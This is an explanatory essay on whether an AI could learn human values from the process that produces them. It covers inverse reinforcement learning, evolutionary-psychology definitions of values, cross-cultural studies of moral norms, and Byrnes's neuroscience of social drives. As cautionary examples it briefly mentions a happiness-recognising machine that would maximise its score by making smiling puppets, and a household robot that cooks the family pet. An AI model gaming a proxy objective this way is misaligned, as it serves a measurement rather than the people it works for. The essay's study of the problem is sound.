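# Whether an AI could learn its values from the process that produces human values

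## What it would mean to learn the process behind human values

Value learning is any method by which an AI infers what people value, instead of having programmers specify it by hand. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people want them to. Most methods start from what people do, such as choosing between two answers, rating a summary or demonstrating a task. Some researchers have proposed starting instead with the generating process, which is whatever turns genes, experience and culture into a person's values. They hope that an AI that knew how people come to value things could work out what they would value in situations nobody has yet faced.

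"Values" here means what a person cares about, including their attitudes to outcomes they have never encountered. A farmer in 1800 had no opinion about air travel, but his concerns about noise, trespass and profit would have shaped one.

### Rewards, values and behaviour

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Suppose a woman buys a warm roll on her way to work. Her reward function is the rule that scores experiences, such as eating the roll or standing in the rain, as good or bad, and so drives her learning. In people it corresponds roughly to the innate drives. Her value function is her learned estimate of how good a situation is, including what she expects it to lead to. She cheers up when she turns into the bakery's street because she has learned what usually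 comes next. Her policy is the rule that determines which action she takes in each situation, such as turning left at the corner if the bakery is open.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines the value of a state as the long-term reward an agent can expect to collect from it under a given policy. In the usual notation,

v(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where s is the starting state, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E stands for the expected value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the first bite scores 10, everything else scores 0, and γ is 0.9. A spot on the pavement two steps before the bite is then worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. If she changes her policy and walks past the bakery from now on, the same spot is worth 0, although her reward function has not changed at all. So a value function depends on what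 an agent does as well as on what it finds rewarding. It is also a narrower thing than "values" in the everyday sense, and how the two are related is a matter of dispute.

A neighbour who sees the woman pass every morning and tries to work out what she is after is doing inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the standard statement of the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they had in mind using IRL to model how people and animals learn, and to give an artificial agent a reward function with which it could do a job well. They also thought that a reward function is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a policy. The woman's policy is a list of turnings, while "she likes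 warm rolls" explains the whole route and still applies when the council closes the road. The proposal to learn the process behind human values applies the same idea one level up, by looking for what produces the reward function.

But the neighbour can't tell from her walks whether she likes the rolls or the baker. Ng and Russell already knew that many reward functions can fit one policy. The neighbour also has to assume something about how her preferences lead to her actions. Alignment researchers call this mapping from a reward function to a policy the planner, and it includes all of an agent's biases and mistakes. If she walks past the bakery one Thursday, she may have been distracted, or she may have started a diet. Treating this as a mistake or as a new goal requires a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what counts as a person's goal or mistake that observation alone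 cannot supply.

### Judgements, values and the process

An AI that is supposed to "learn human values" could be learning any of three things. A rough notation keeps them apart:

judgement = J(values, beliefs, situation)

values = G(genes, experience, culture)

J is how a person reaches a verdict on a particular case. V is the set of values that go into that verdict, meaning what the person cares about. G is the process that produces those values. The letters are shorthand and do not imply that anyone could write G down, or that values and beliefs separate cleanly in a real person.

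Which of these an AI learns can make a large difference. Suppose Ruth and Daniel each find a lost wallet in a busy café and hand it in. Both say that a finder should return a wallet. Ruth is picturing the owner at home, going through his pockets, while Daniel has noticed the camera over the till and is afraid of being caught. Nobody could tell them apart from a record of how they behave while somebody is watching. But if they each found a wallet on an empty footpath at night, Ruth would still return it and Daniel would keep it.

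An AI that had learned only Ruth and Daniel's judgements from a thousand café cases would score perfectly on those cases but have no basis for predicting the footpath case. If it had learned V, it would predict the footpath case correctly, because it would know that Ruth cares about the owner, that Daniel cares about punishment, and that Daniel now believes nobody can see him. Daniel's values are the same as they were in the café, and only his belief and the situation have changed.

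V describes only what Ruth cares about today, so even an exact version might not be enough to predict her values in new circumstances. If she moves to a town where strangers cheat her for ten years, whether her sympathy survives may depend on whether it came from an inborn response to other people's distress, praise from her parents, or a church she has since left. V might also not be enough to predict how she would act if the wallet belonged to a company and there were no owner at home to picture. G would help in both cases, because it takes experience as an input and would include whatever triggers her sympathy. But G describes how lives produce values in general, so a learner that had recovered it would still need Ruth's genes and history, or some good substitute, to work out her values. For many purposes, it would be easier to ask her.

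*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) retells an old machine learning parable with the same structure as the wallet case. Engineers trained a classifier to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did extremely well, even on pictures they had held back from training, but badly on new ones. They had photographed the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy one, so the classifier had learned to measure brightness. Detecting tanks and measuring brightness both fitted all the data the engineers had, and they found out which rule the classifier had learned only when they tested it on pictures where brightness no longer indicated whether a tank was present.

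### From what people value to why they value it

Value learning began as a response to the difficulty of writing values down. Soares discusses Bill Hibbard's 2001 suggestion to train a system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and posture, then have a more powerful machine bring about as much recognised happiness as possible. Such a machine would do best by manufacturing huge numbers of cheap puppets with smiling faces, a flaw Hibbard later acknowledged. Banning puppets would not help much, because the machine would move on to the next easiest way of setting off the recogniser. Soares compares the problem to recognising cats in video, where nobody can write the rule for "cat" by hand but people can train a system that learns it.

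The idea of treating values this way goes back to Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. As LessWrong, a forum that has carried much of this literature, summarises it in its entry on the subject, Dewey argued against plain reinforcement learning on the ground that an agent maximising a particular reward may drift away from what people value. Dewey's alternative was to leave the agent uncertain. Its designers give it a pool of possible utility functions, each of which assigns every outcome a number for how good it is, and a rule for how probable each one is given everything the agent has observed. The agent then rates a course of events h by the average

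score(h) = Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

taken over every utility function U in the pool. Say an agent gives 80% to "the residents want the meadow kept" and 20% to "the residents want a car park", and that paving the meadow rates −10 on the first and +10 on the second. Paving scores −6, so the agent leaves the meadow alone, and a residents' meeting could change its mind. All the difficulty is now in P. Somebody has to decide which utility functions go into the pool and how much a given observation should count for or against each of them. An account of how people come by their values would be one way to fill that gap.

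In practice, most of the field has used people's preferences instead. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 53% treated values as static. The preference figure partly reflects how they chose the sample, which consisted of papers citing four well-known ones, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. The figure for static values is uncertain, since pairs of annotators agreed on that question only 51% of the time. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, so the finding that most papers offer no definition is more reliable.

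The complaint about preferences appears earlier in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016), which points out that a preference, as economists define it, is a black box that takes in a state of the world and outputs a choice. This is fine for modelling markets but not much help when the world changes. Sotala gives the example of American law, which traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, to an indefinite height. Once planes existed, this rule would have made every long flight trespass on many properties. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. The result seems sensible, because landowners lost little that they cared about and everybody gained a new way to travel. But a machine that had stored only the preference "ownership extends upwards without limit" could not have reached it, because it would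 have had no record of the reasons for that preference.

The aeroplane example shows that a learner needs to know what lies behind a stated preference. In this case, that may just be other values, such as quiet and the use of one's fields, and a learner could know about those without any idea of how people come to have them. In the notation above, the example is a good argument for moving from J to V, but moving on to G needs a further argument.

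Several authors have tried to supply it. *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020) starts from latent preferences, which no observed choice has yet revealed but which might be visible at an earlier stage of the process that produces decisions. The agenda also describes a dilemma about how broadly to state a preference. "I like cake better than cookies", taken as a general rule, can lead to inconsistent rankings. "I like cake better than cookies at this precise moment" avoids that but tells a machine almost nothing about what the person will prefer tomorrow. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) starts from the claim that people are not built to maximise any utility function, then asks how the architecture of human cognition leads to the values people have, and how to design AI systems in the same way. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* calls for a definition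 of human values based on a scientific theory of "not only what humans value, but why they value it". Ideally the theory would come with a "theory of errors" to show when people are likely to be wrong about what they value, for instance because their surroundings are very unlike those in which their intuitions evolved.

### The argument in five premises

Put together from these sources, the case for having an AI learn the generating process needs five premises:

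1. A generating process exists, and it has enough structure for someone to specify it.
2. Obtainable evidence is enough to identify it.
3. It predicts what people would value in new cases.
4. A machine given the process would come to hold the values.
5. Those values are ones the machine ought to act on.

Half of premise 1 is hardly in doubt, since people get their values somehow. The other half claims that G can be described compactly. If the shortest accurate account of G had to include every detail of every life, an AI would gain nothing by learning G instead of the values themselves. According to *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, the evolved machinery behind moral intuitions gives only an approximate partial ordering of outcomes, ranking some pairs and leaving others unranked. It yields a clear judgment against killing everyone but almost none about the geography of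 Jupiter's moons. Many utility functions are compatible with such an ordering, so even complete knowledge of this part of G would not narrow them to one.

Something is identifiable when the available evidence, given the assumptions made, determines it uniquely. For G, the evidence would have to come from behaviour, culture and what is known of the brain, and the example of the neighbour at the window showed how far behaviour alone may fall short. In the discussion under *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, one reader doubted that modelling the generators of a thing is easier than modelling the thing itself, arguing that humans are much easier to model than evolution. The agenda's author agreed that it is "definitely harder", but defended the work as a bet that the easier methods will fail. So premise 2 may be false even if premise 1 is true, because a process may have a neat structure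 that nobody can recover.

Most of the appeal comes from premise 3. Engineers use the term distribution shift for a change between the situations in which something was learned and those in which it is used. The footpath at night was a small shift, and the aeroplane was a larger one. Sotala quotes a case from the psychologists Ira Roseman and Craig Smith that suggests how knowing a process could help. In their theory, people feel sad whenever they judge that they have lost something they value, whatever it is. So if people one day learn to clone themselves, a man who wants to do it and believes he has lost the ability will be sad. The prediction is hard to doubt, though nobody has observed such a man. But it assumes that he wants to clone himself, and whether people would want to is harder to predict.

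Premises 1 to 3 could all be true of a machine that does not care about people at all. Soares points out that humans understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, yet they do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. Understanding the process that made them gave them no motive to serve its "purpose". Premise 4 therefore depends on what it means to give a machine the process. It could mean giving the machine a description of G, which it can use to predict people, or having the machine run something like G itself and develop its own values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the second option associative value accretion in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 20* describes it as having an AI acquire values the way humans appear to, from some starting machinery and interaction with its surroundings.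 With this option, the inputs matter as much as the machinery, so G may produce different values in a computer, which has no genes or childhood.

Premise 5 says that a machine that learned values just like ours ought to act on them. This is a different kind of claim from the other four premises, and no experiment would settle it. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* explicitly sets the question aside. It covers what people's moral intuitions are and why they have them, but not David Hume's problem of how a statement about what is the case could establish what ought to be. Other proposals correct the values people already have. Coherent extrapolated volition, for example, asks what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Some correction of this sort seems hard to avoid, because Daniel's fear of the camera comes from genes, experience and culture just as Ruth's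 sympathy does. A faithful copy of the process would produce both kinds of finder, so anyone who wanted only machines like Ruth would have to say why her values are the better ones to copy.

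## Evolution as the origin of human values

Natural selection is the earliest stage of the process that produces human values, since it shaped the brains that childhood and culture then work on. It might also supply a definition of those values. Smart and colleagues point out that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning, and telling an AI to learn human values may leave unclear what "human values" covers. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (December 2025), Roger Dearnaley, an independent alignment researcher and former AI engineer, defines human values as people's evolved adaptations, as social animals, concerning which outcomes they prefer. An adaptation is a trait that spread through a species because it helped the animals that had it to leave descendants. Evolutionary psychology tries to explain minds in terms of such traits.

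The definition is broad, and Dearnaley's examples include a liking for flowers, seashores, honesty and temperatures around 75°F (24°C). Some adaptations concern what people want for themselves and their relatives, which would include all the money in the local bank vaults. Others are compromises that let people live together, such as accepting that nearly all of that money belongs to other people.

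Some adaptations may be rules that turn experience into values. In the discussion under his post, Dearnaley imagines that people who grow up in a threatened society consistently come to value group cohesion over individual freedom. If that tendency were an adaptation, his definition of human values would include the whole rule: if your society was in danger during your formative years, give cohesion more weight. In the earlier notation, such a rule is part of G, so his "human values" are closer to the generating process than to any one person's values.

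He also thinks this part of the process has a compact description, because it fits in a genome of about 4 gigabytes. The genome is actually under one gigabyte at two bits per letter, which strengthens his point. But a genome needs a womb, a body and a childhood to produce values, and nobody can infer a preference from its letters.

### An earlier version based on mammals

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) proposed an evolutionary starting point for value learning. They informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, they use seven emotional systems listed by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. All mammals share these systems, which depend largely on old brain structures beneath the cortex.

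An AI that infers values from behaviour has to start with some assumption about those values, and Sarma and Hay want to use the list as that assumption. With a better starting assumption, the AI needs fewer examples and does less damage while learning. They imagine a household robot that correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious, misses the family's attachment to it, and cooks it. A robot that expected mammals to form bonds of care would presumably need much less evidence to leave the pet alone.

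Sarma and Hay also hope that a shared foundation will make human disagreements easier to resolve. If one friend wants Indian food and another wants Italian, the first may simply like spice and the second noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit both. They suggest that many conflicts between cultures could be resolved in the same way. Some probably could, but shared drives can also cause conflict, as when two families want the same field, and the list of drives includes rage as well as care.

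The underlying science is unsettled. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, wanted to ensure that the research behind value alignment was sound enough to use in designing AI systems. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) describes the mammalian approach as only "loosely based" on affective neuroscience, the study of how brains produce emotions. Dearnaley concedes that quite a lot of current evolutionary psychology, his own chosen field, amounts to "plausible just-so-hypotheses", because it is much easier to think up an evolutionary explanation for a social primate's behaviour than to test it.

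He therefore offers evolutionary psychology as a definition of the target and a place to start, and acknowledges that it does not yet describe human values in detail. Producing that description would mean more or less solving the field, and probably neurology and psychology as well, with AIs doing most of the work. This is useful if value learning has stalled for lack of a definition, but it gives much less support to premise 2, the claim that obtainable evidence is enough to identify the process.

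### Why the result is only a partial ordering

Even a complete evolutionary psychology would leave many choices open, because it would give only a partial ordering of outcomes, with some pairs unranked. A utility function ranks every pair and fixes the size of the gap between them. Dearnaley points out that even on familiar matters, such as how to trade individual rights against group cohesion, societies have arrived at different norms that are all compatible with human nature.

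Take a town behind a sea wall. The townspeople could make everybody take turns to watch the wall, or they could rely on volunteers. Suppose that evolved intuitions rank both arrangements above the town drowning but do not rank them against each other. Here are two utility functions that fit:

| Outcome | First function | Second function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The town survives with volunteers | 10 | 6 |
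| The town survives with a compulsory rota | 6 | 10 |
| The town drowns | 0 | 0 |

An AI using the first function would call for volunteers, and one using the second would draw up a rota. Both functions are consistent with the whole partial ordering. The definition is most useful for excluding functions that aren't, such as one that gave drowning the highest score. Dearnaley is happy that this leaves engineers with many good design choices, though somebody still has to make them. He expects a flexible species to adapt its norms to its circumstances.

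When there is risk, the order of the outcomes isn't enough to determine the best option. Suppose that relying on volunteers carries a 1% chance that the town drowns. On the first function, this option scores 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9, which still beats the 6 for a safe rota. Now change the score for drowning from 0 to −1,000. The three outcomes stay in the same order, but relying on volunteers scores 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, so the rota wins.

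Dearnaley wants AIs to treat human survival as a hard constraint and to avoid irreversible choices that people might regret. He thinks human intuitions are clear that extinction is about as bad as anything could be. That may well be true, but a partial ordering of outcomes isn't enough to support it, because it doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than another.

### What selection favours and what it builds

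Selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, but this does not mean that people want more descendants. In *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, Tooby and Cosmides (2015) describe organisms as "adaptation executers, not fitness pursuers", where fitness is roughly success in passing on one's genes. They argue that whether running helps an animal survive depends on whether it runs away from a lion or towards it. Selection therefore acts on the link between information and behaviour, and keeps the brain circuits that produced useful links in the past. An animal with such circuits needs no concept of reproduction. They also argue that no brain could work out, in every situation it met, what would maximise its descendants over the long term.

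People's behaviour fits this account. Many men pay for sex with prostitutes who they hope are using contraception, but sperm banks have to pay men to donate. In wealthy countries, people who can afford more children tend to have fewer. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight describes a popular argument that this is a warning for AI, because selection "trained" people to reproduce and they ended up doing what feels good while birth rates fell.

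The circuits are also old. According to Tooby and Cosmides, a complex one takes hundreds of generations to evolve, so even farming is too recent to have produced any. City dwellers still have brains that evolved while their ancestors lived in bands of 50 to 150 people. Simple changes can happen faster, as when some populations that kept livestock evolved the ability to digest milk as adults. But humans never evolved the enzymes to digest cellulose, which is made of sugar, even though they and their ancestors were surrounded by it for millions of years.

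Dearnaley uses the human taste for digestible sugar as his example of an adaptation that no longer suits its surroundings. For a forager, a ripe fig was sweet and nourishing, and eating it helped her raise children. A machine that studied the whole history of this taste could conclude that people value sweetness, that they value health, or that they value fitness. Each conclusion would fit the foraging record, because sweetness, health and fitness went together.

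Suppose an AI is deciding whether to serve cake to a diabetic man of sixty whose children have grown up. If it infers that he values sweetness, it should serve the cake. If it infers that he values health, it should take the cake away, or perhaps offer him a drug that reduces his appetite. If it infers that he values reproductive fitness, the cake is irrelevant and it should take him to a sperm bank. A good sugar-free cake would serve his values under the first two interpretations but not the third.

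Knowing more evolutionary history would not settle what the man's goal is, because each reading picks out a real part of that history. Selection produced the taste for sugar, the taste tracked nourishment, and nourishment led to descendants. Choosing sugar, nourishment or descendants as his goal requires a normative assumption. Asking him would help, since most people like sugar and also do not want to die, but his answer would be evidence about what he cares about now, not about where his sweet tooth came from.

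Dearnaley does not want AIs to maximise anyone's fitness. He admits that evolutionary psychology "doesn't really answer" the question of how to choose between the values people have and the values they would have if they had evolved for modern life, because it makes its best predictions about species in equilibrium with their surroundings. He falls back on something like coherent extrapolated volition. He had presented his proposal as an alternative to that idea, but he largely agreed with a reader who remarked that falling back on it makes the proposal a continuation.

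### Evidence for shared moral norms

If people everywhere inherit the same moral psychology, distant societies should approve of some of the same things. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested a version of this prediction. They theorise that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory, the mathematics of situations where each party's result depends on what the others do, to identify seven cooperative behaviours: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting property. They predicted that people in every society would regard all seven as morally good.

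Curry and colleagues studied 60 societies from a large archive of ethnographies, using a standard sample designed to keep the societies as independent of one another as possible. The archive held at least 1,200 pages on each society, and a trained ethnographer had lived in each one for more than a year. The researchers gathered 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and judged whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. They found 962 such verdicts, of which 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a show of dominance. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk treated respect for property as good.

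The 99.9% is the share of verdicts that were positive, not the share of societies that had all seven norms. The researchers found an average of 4.4 norms per society, and they found fairness in only nine of the 60. They attribute much of this to thin records, since they found more norms in societies with more paragraphs. They also counted fairness only where a division settled or prevented a dispute, which excluded much ordinary sharing.

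The coding also has weaknesses. A bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as a positive verdict. Two authors did the first round of coding, and a third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, agreed with them only moderately before they discussed their differences (0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But all their disagreements were about whether a paragraph contained a verdict, not whether the verdict was positive or negative. *Gods are watching and so what?* warns more generally that databases of coded ethnographies suffer from missing data and unrepresentative samples.

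Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the test to 256 societies. They built a dictionary of words associated with each norm, from "fealty" to "split the difference", and had a computer count those words in 9,653 paragraphs. Curry is an author of both studies. The percentages below show how many societies had each norm according to each method. The later study counts generosity along with bravery, so the bravery figures are not directly comparable.

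| Norm | Hand coding, 60 societies | Word count, same 60 | Word count, all 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helping relatives | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The middle column shows that the word count usually flags too many paragraphs. Human coders found family values in 138 of the paragraphs from the original sample. The computer caught 110 of those but flagged another 469. Alfano and colleagues argue that the error is about the same in the new societies, so the true figures there are probably close to the hand-coded ones. This is plausible, but relying on it makes the larger study a weak independent check.

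They also read some of the paragraphs themselves and found apparent counterexamples. One ethnographer reported that the !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and that their heroes are healers. Alfano and colleagues suggest that in such cases moral values compete but none stops being valued. It seems more likely that the !Kung just don't prize this kind of bravery.

The studies are good evidence that approval of cooperation is very widespread, but weaker evidence that this approval is an evolved adaptation, which Dearnaley's definition requires. People everywhere face similar problems and could have invented similar solutions, and Curry and colleagues themselves count "inventions, and institutions" among the sources of morality. In a comment printed with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that the researchers make no specific claims about what is innate and what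 people learn.

Bloom also thinks that morality covers more than cooperation. People everywhere care about sex and the treatment of the dead, and a man who has sex with a pig outrages his neighbours for reasons other than failing to cooperate. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* likewise criticises the theory for neglecting disgust. Curry and colleagues reply that disposing of corpses is partly a matter of public health, and that people moralise disgust when it helps solve a cooperative problem. They admit that sexual morality is still poorly understood.

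Curry and colleagues had the impression from the ethnographies that societies shared the seven values but ranked them differently. Some societies put family before the group, and others did the reverse. Some demanded revenge where others preferred to keep the peace. The researchers could not measure these rankings because they recorded only whether a norm was present. If they are right, this is what we would expect from Dearnaley's partial ordering. People would agree that loyalty to family and loyalty to the group are both good, but have no common answer when the two conflict.

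### Conflict, dominance and tribalism

People can disagree even when they all accept the same norm. In another comment on the 60-society study, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another to earn some money. The player who did more work thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other preferred an equal split as fairer.

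A reader of Dearnaley's post objected that human values conflict so badly that they are "a problem not a solution". Dearnaley replied that his definition covers only the values that the great majority share because they share genes, and that it does not rank the rest. The reader thought the split was closer to 50–50 on political questions, where people cannot each have their own way. Dearnaley had also suggested that 2–4% of people might carry gene variants that give them different values, and he left open what an AI should do about them. Both figures are guesses, but the fewer values people share, the less the definition can guide an AI on the questions they argue about.

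The same reader warned that copying human values into an AI would not make it safe, because those values include ambition and the urge to dominate. Dearnaley agreed that copying all of them would be dangerous. He wants an AI to serve human values without having the whole set. For example, most people think that nobody should kill human beings, "especially in my own case", and he wants the AI to keep the general principle without the special concern for itself. The AI would still have to deal with people whose strongest wish is to rule over others. On this problem, Dearnaley can appeal to the evolved compromises that stop people from emptying the bank vaults.

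However, those compromises have often applied only within the group. The reader called universal concern for humanity "a late and strange development" and expected an AI that took its values from evolutionary psychology to lean towards tribalism. The cross-cultural evidence partly supports this objection. The examples of cooperation that Curry and colleagues looked for included favouring members of one's own group, avenging a dead relative, and going to war to defend the group. Their examples of respect for property included not stealing "from your group at least". Alfano and colleagues quote a report that among the Bedouin, stealing an enemy's cattle was "an exploit to be proud of".

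Dearnaley accepts that people on the savannah were tribal. But he thinks people who now live in a trading society of eight billion, some of them in nuclear-armed alliances, should count the whole species as their tribe, along with their pets, and treat the instinct for small tribes as out of date. The reader answered that technologically advanced tribalists were destroying each other at that moment. Dearnaley's advice is good, and it gets some support from the evolved sense of fairness he describes, in which every member of a society counts. But that sense of fairness does not determine who belongs to the society. Dearnaley includes the whole species because of nuclear weapons and extinction, which no ancestral human had to consider.

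## Innate drives and learning within a lifetime

People inherit much the same instincts, but one person grows up to love chess and another to love choral evensong, though no gene specifies either. As they grow up, very old instincts become attached to things that each person has to learn about from scratch. An AI could not learn the process that produces human values without learning how this happens. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, published a detailed proposal in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), a preprint whose third version appeared in May 2026.

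### A fixed subsystem and a learning subsystem

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The steering subsystem, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that the genes specify. It contains the innate drives, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good, so it supplies the reward function. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts almost blank, with random connections, and learns from experience everything a person understands about the world, such as what a cow is.

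Byrnes's view is a compromise between two older ones. Steven Pinker and others hold that evolution equipped the brain with separate innate modules for language, physics, social relations and so on. Jacob Cannell, a startup founder who blogs about AI and neuroscience, sees the brain as a "universal learning machine", in which one powerful algorithm learns all of these. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes applies Cannell's view to the cortex and its neighbours and Pinker's to the hypothalamus and brainstem.

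He guesses that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (a program outlined in near-English). Cannell thought that sounded reasonable. A comment under *The heritability of human values* suggests that describing everything an adult likes and wants, by comparison, might take millions or billions of lines. After all, people have about 25,000 genes but roughly 100 trillion connections between brain cells. If these guesses are roughly right, the innate part of the process that generates human values is far more compact than the values it helps to produce, though it still needs a learning system and childhood experience to produce them.

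### The symbol grounding problem

Suppose Maya is pleased to hear from a colleague that the director admired her report. In Byrnes's model, her pleasure depends on her steering subsystem, which has no circuits for directors or reports. Those concepts exist only in her cortex, as unlabelled patterns, which Byrnes illustrates with entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". If the director had admired somebody else's report, most of the same patterns would have been active, but Maya would have felt quite different.

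In this setting, the symbol grounding problem is to explain how fixed circuits can respond to the right learned concepts. Genes can specify a circuit that connects to the nerves carrying signals from the eye, because those nerves grow in predictable places. But genes cannot specify a connection to the cells that will later represent "my director".

### Byrnes's four ingredients

Byrnes begins with innate detectors, which run simple calculations on what a person sees, hears, smells or touches. One reacts to skittering spiders, but it also reacts to centipedes and misses a dangerous spider that sits still and looks odd. Other detectors react to conspecifics (members of one's own species) through their faces, voices or ways of walking. Some evidence suggests that the human brainstem has a face detector that actually responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. Byrnes proposes that all the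 detectors for people switch on a shared signal in the steering subsystem, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. He is confident that such detectors exist, because nearly all animals have innate ways of behaving towards their own kind, but he can only guess where the flag is.

Detectors can't explain why a man feels nervous when somebody tells him there is a spider behind him. For this, Byrnes adds short-term predictors, mostly in the striatum and amygdala. Each one learns which patterns in the cortex tend to accompany a particular reaction of the steering subsystem, and its output can then set off that reaction by itself. A simple learning rule would be

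new output = old output + η × (actual reaction − old output)

where η, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Say seeing a spider produces a fear reaction of strength 1, and η is 0.5. If the man keeps hearing the word "spider" at such moments, the predictor's output for that word rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. After that, the word alone is enough to alarm him. No gene had to specify where "spider" would be stored, because the predictor found the pattern by its timing.

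If the man was daydreaming about a beach holiday when the spider appeared, the predictor might wrongly link fear to beaches. Byrnes's third ingredient, control over attention and the learning rate, helps prevent this. The spider detector forces the man's attention onto what he is seeing, so he stops thinking about the beach. The predictor that uses visual information learns only while he is attending to his surroundings, so he ends up nervous about cobwebs and a certain corner of the basement.

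The fourth ingredient extends this to other people's feelings. When Maya notices her friend Owen, the flag briefly interrupts her attention to her own bodily feelings. The part of her cortex that models feelings can then settle on whatever best fits her other thoughts, which are about Owen. If he looks as if he is in pain, her concept of pain becomes active. A predictor that learned from her own pain responds to that concept, and the steering subsystem receives a pain signal while the flag marks it as somebody else's. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It lasts a fraction of a second, and Maya doesn't have to try to see things from Owen's point of view.

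Suppose Owen stubs his toe and Maya's predictor outputs 0.8, although she is not in pain. With a learning rate η of 0.5, the rule would cut the output to 0.4, then to 0.2 the next time, and soon his injuries would have no effect on it. Byrnes therefore proposes that this predictor learns only while she is attending to her own body. When she is looking at Owen, η is 0 and the output stays at 0.8.

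If this is right, social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or think. This is because the steering subsystem has signals for pain and goosebumps but not for particular things a person might see or think about, such as a saxophone.

Byrnes calls the two-part division of the brain, the innate detectors and the predictors "rock-solid in my mind". He feels "pretty good" about the roles of attention and learning rate, and somewhat less sure of the empathetic simulations. He calls the particular social drives he builds from these parts "much more new and speculative", and expects them to be oversimplified at best.

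### From a friend's smile to a lasting value

The main speculative drive comes from what Byrnes calls the compassion/spite circuit. Suppose Owen turns round at one of Maya's jokes, catches her eye and smiles. Her detectors for faces and eye contact switch on the flag and draw her attention to him. For a moment she stops attending to her own feelings, and her thought that Owen is amused activates the predictor for pleasure. Together, the flag and the predictor signal to her steering subsystem that another person is pleased.

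Whether this is good news depends on who the person is. Byrnes adds a signal that runs from friend to enemy, and uses physical arousal as a measure of how much is at stake in the encounter. Roughly,

reward = friendliness × importance × the other person's apparent pleasure

To use invented numbers, if Owen's pleasure is 0.8, his friendliness +0.5 and his importance 1, Maya's reward is their product, 0.4. If her boss is equally friendly and equally pleased but twice as important, her reward is 0.8. For a rival with the same pleasure and importance as Owen but a friendliness of −0.5, her reward is −0.4, and she would enjoy seeing him suffer. Byrnes doubts that the real relationship is this simple, since very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself. He also knows of nobody who has found the neurons that carry the friend-or-enemy signal.

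The reward then changes what Maya wants. Her brain's learning algorithm gives credit to the concepts that were active just before the reward, such as telling Owen a joke or being liked by him. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes calls the result a desire, a learned concept that now seems good in itself. Desires keep changing throughout life, and a desire that stops predicting reward soon fades.

According to Byrnes, Maya's fondness for Owen lasts while he is away because the predictors feed into the steering subsystem, so a thought alone can trigger a real reward. For example, she may realise an hour later that an odd remark of his was a compliment, and enjoy it then. If only direct perception counted, her fondness might fade whenever he went away, because she would learn that an absent friend's happiness does nothing for her. Somebody afraid of spiders would likewise learn to feel better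 by closing her eyes.

Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four types, depending on whether Maya regards the other person as a friend and whether that person is thinking about her.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about Maya |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friend | Sympathy reward: she likes to see them happy and hates to see them suffer | Approval reward: she likes them to think well of her |
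| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: she likes to see them suffer | Provocation reward: she likes to pick fights with them |

When Owen smiles at a woman's joke, she gets approval reward. If she had instead seen him through a café window, smiling at a letter, she would have gotten sympathy reward. The same circuit produces both, but it tends to fire strongly when somebody looks at her or calls her name, and at those moments that person is nearly always thinking about her.

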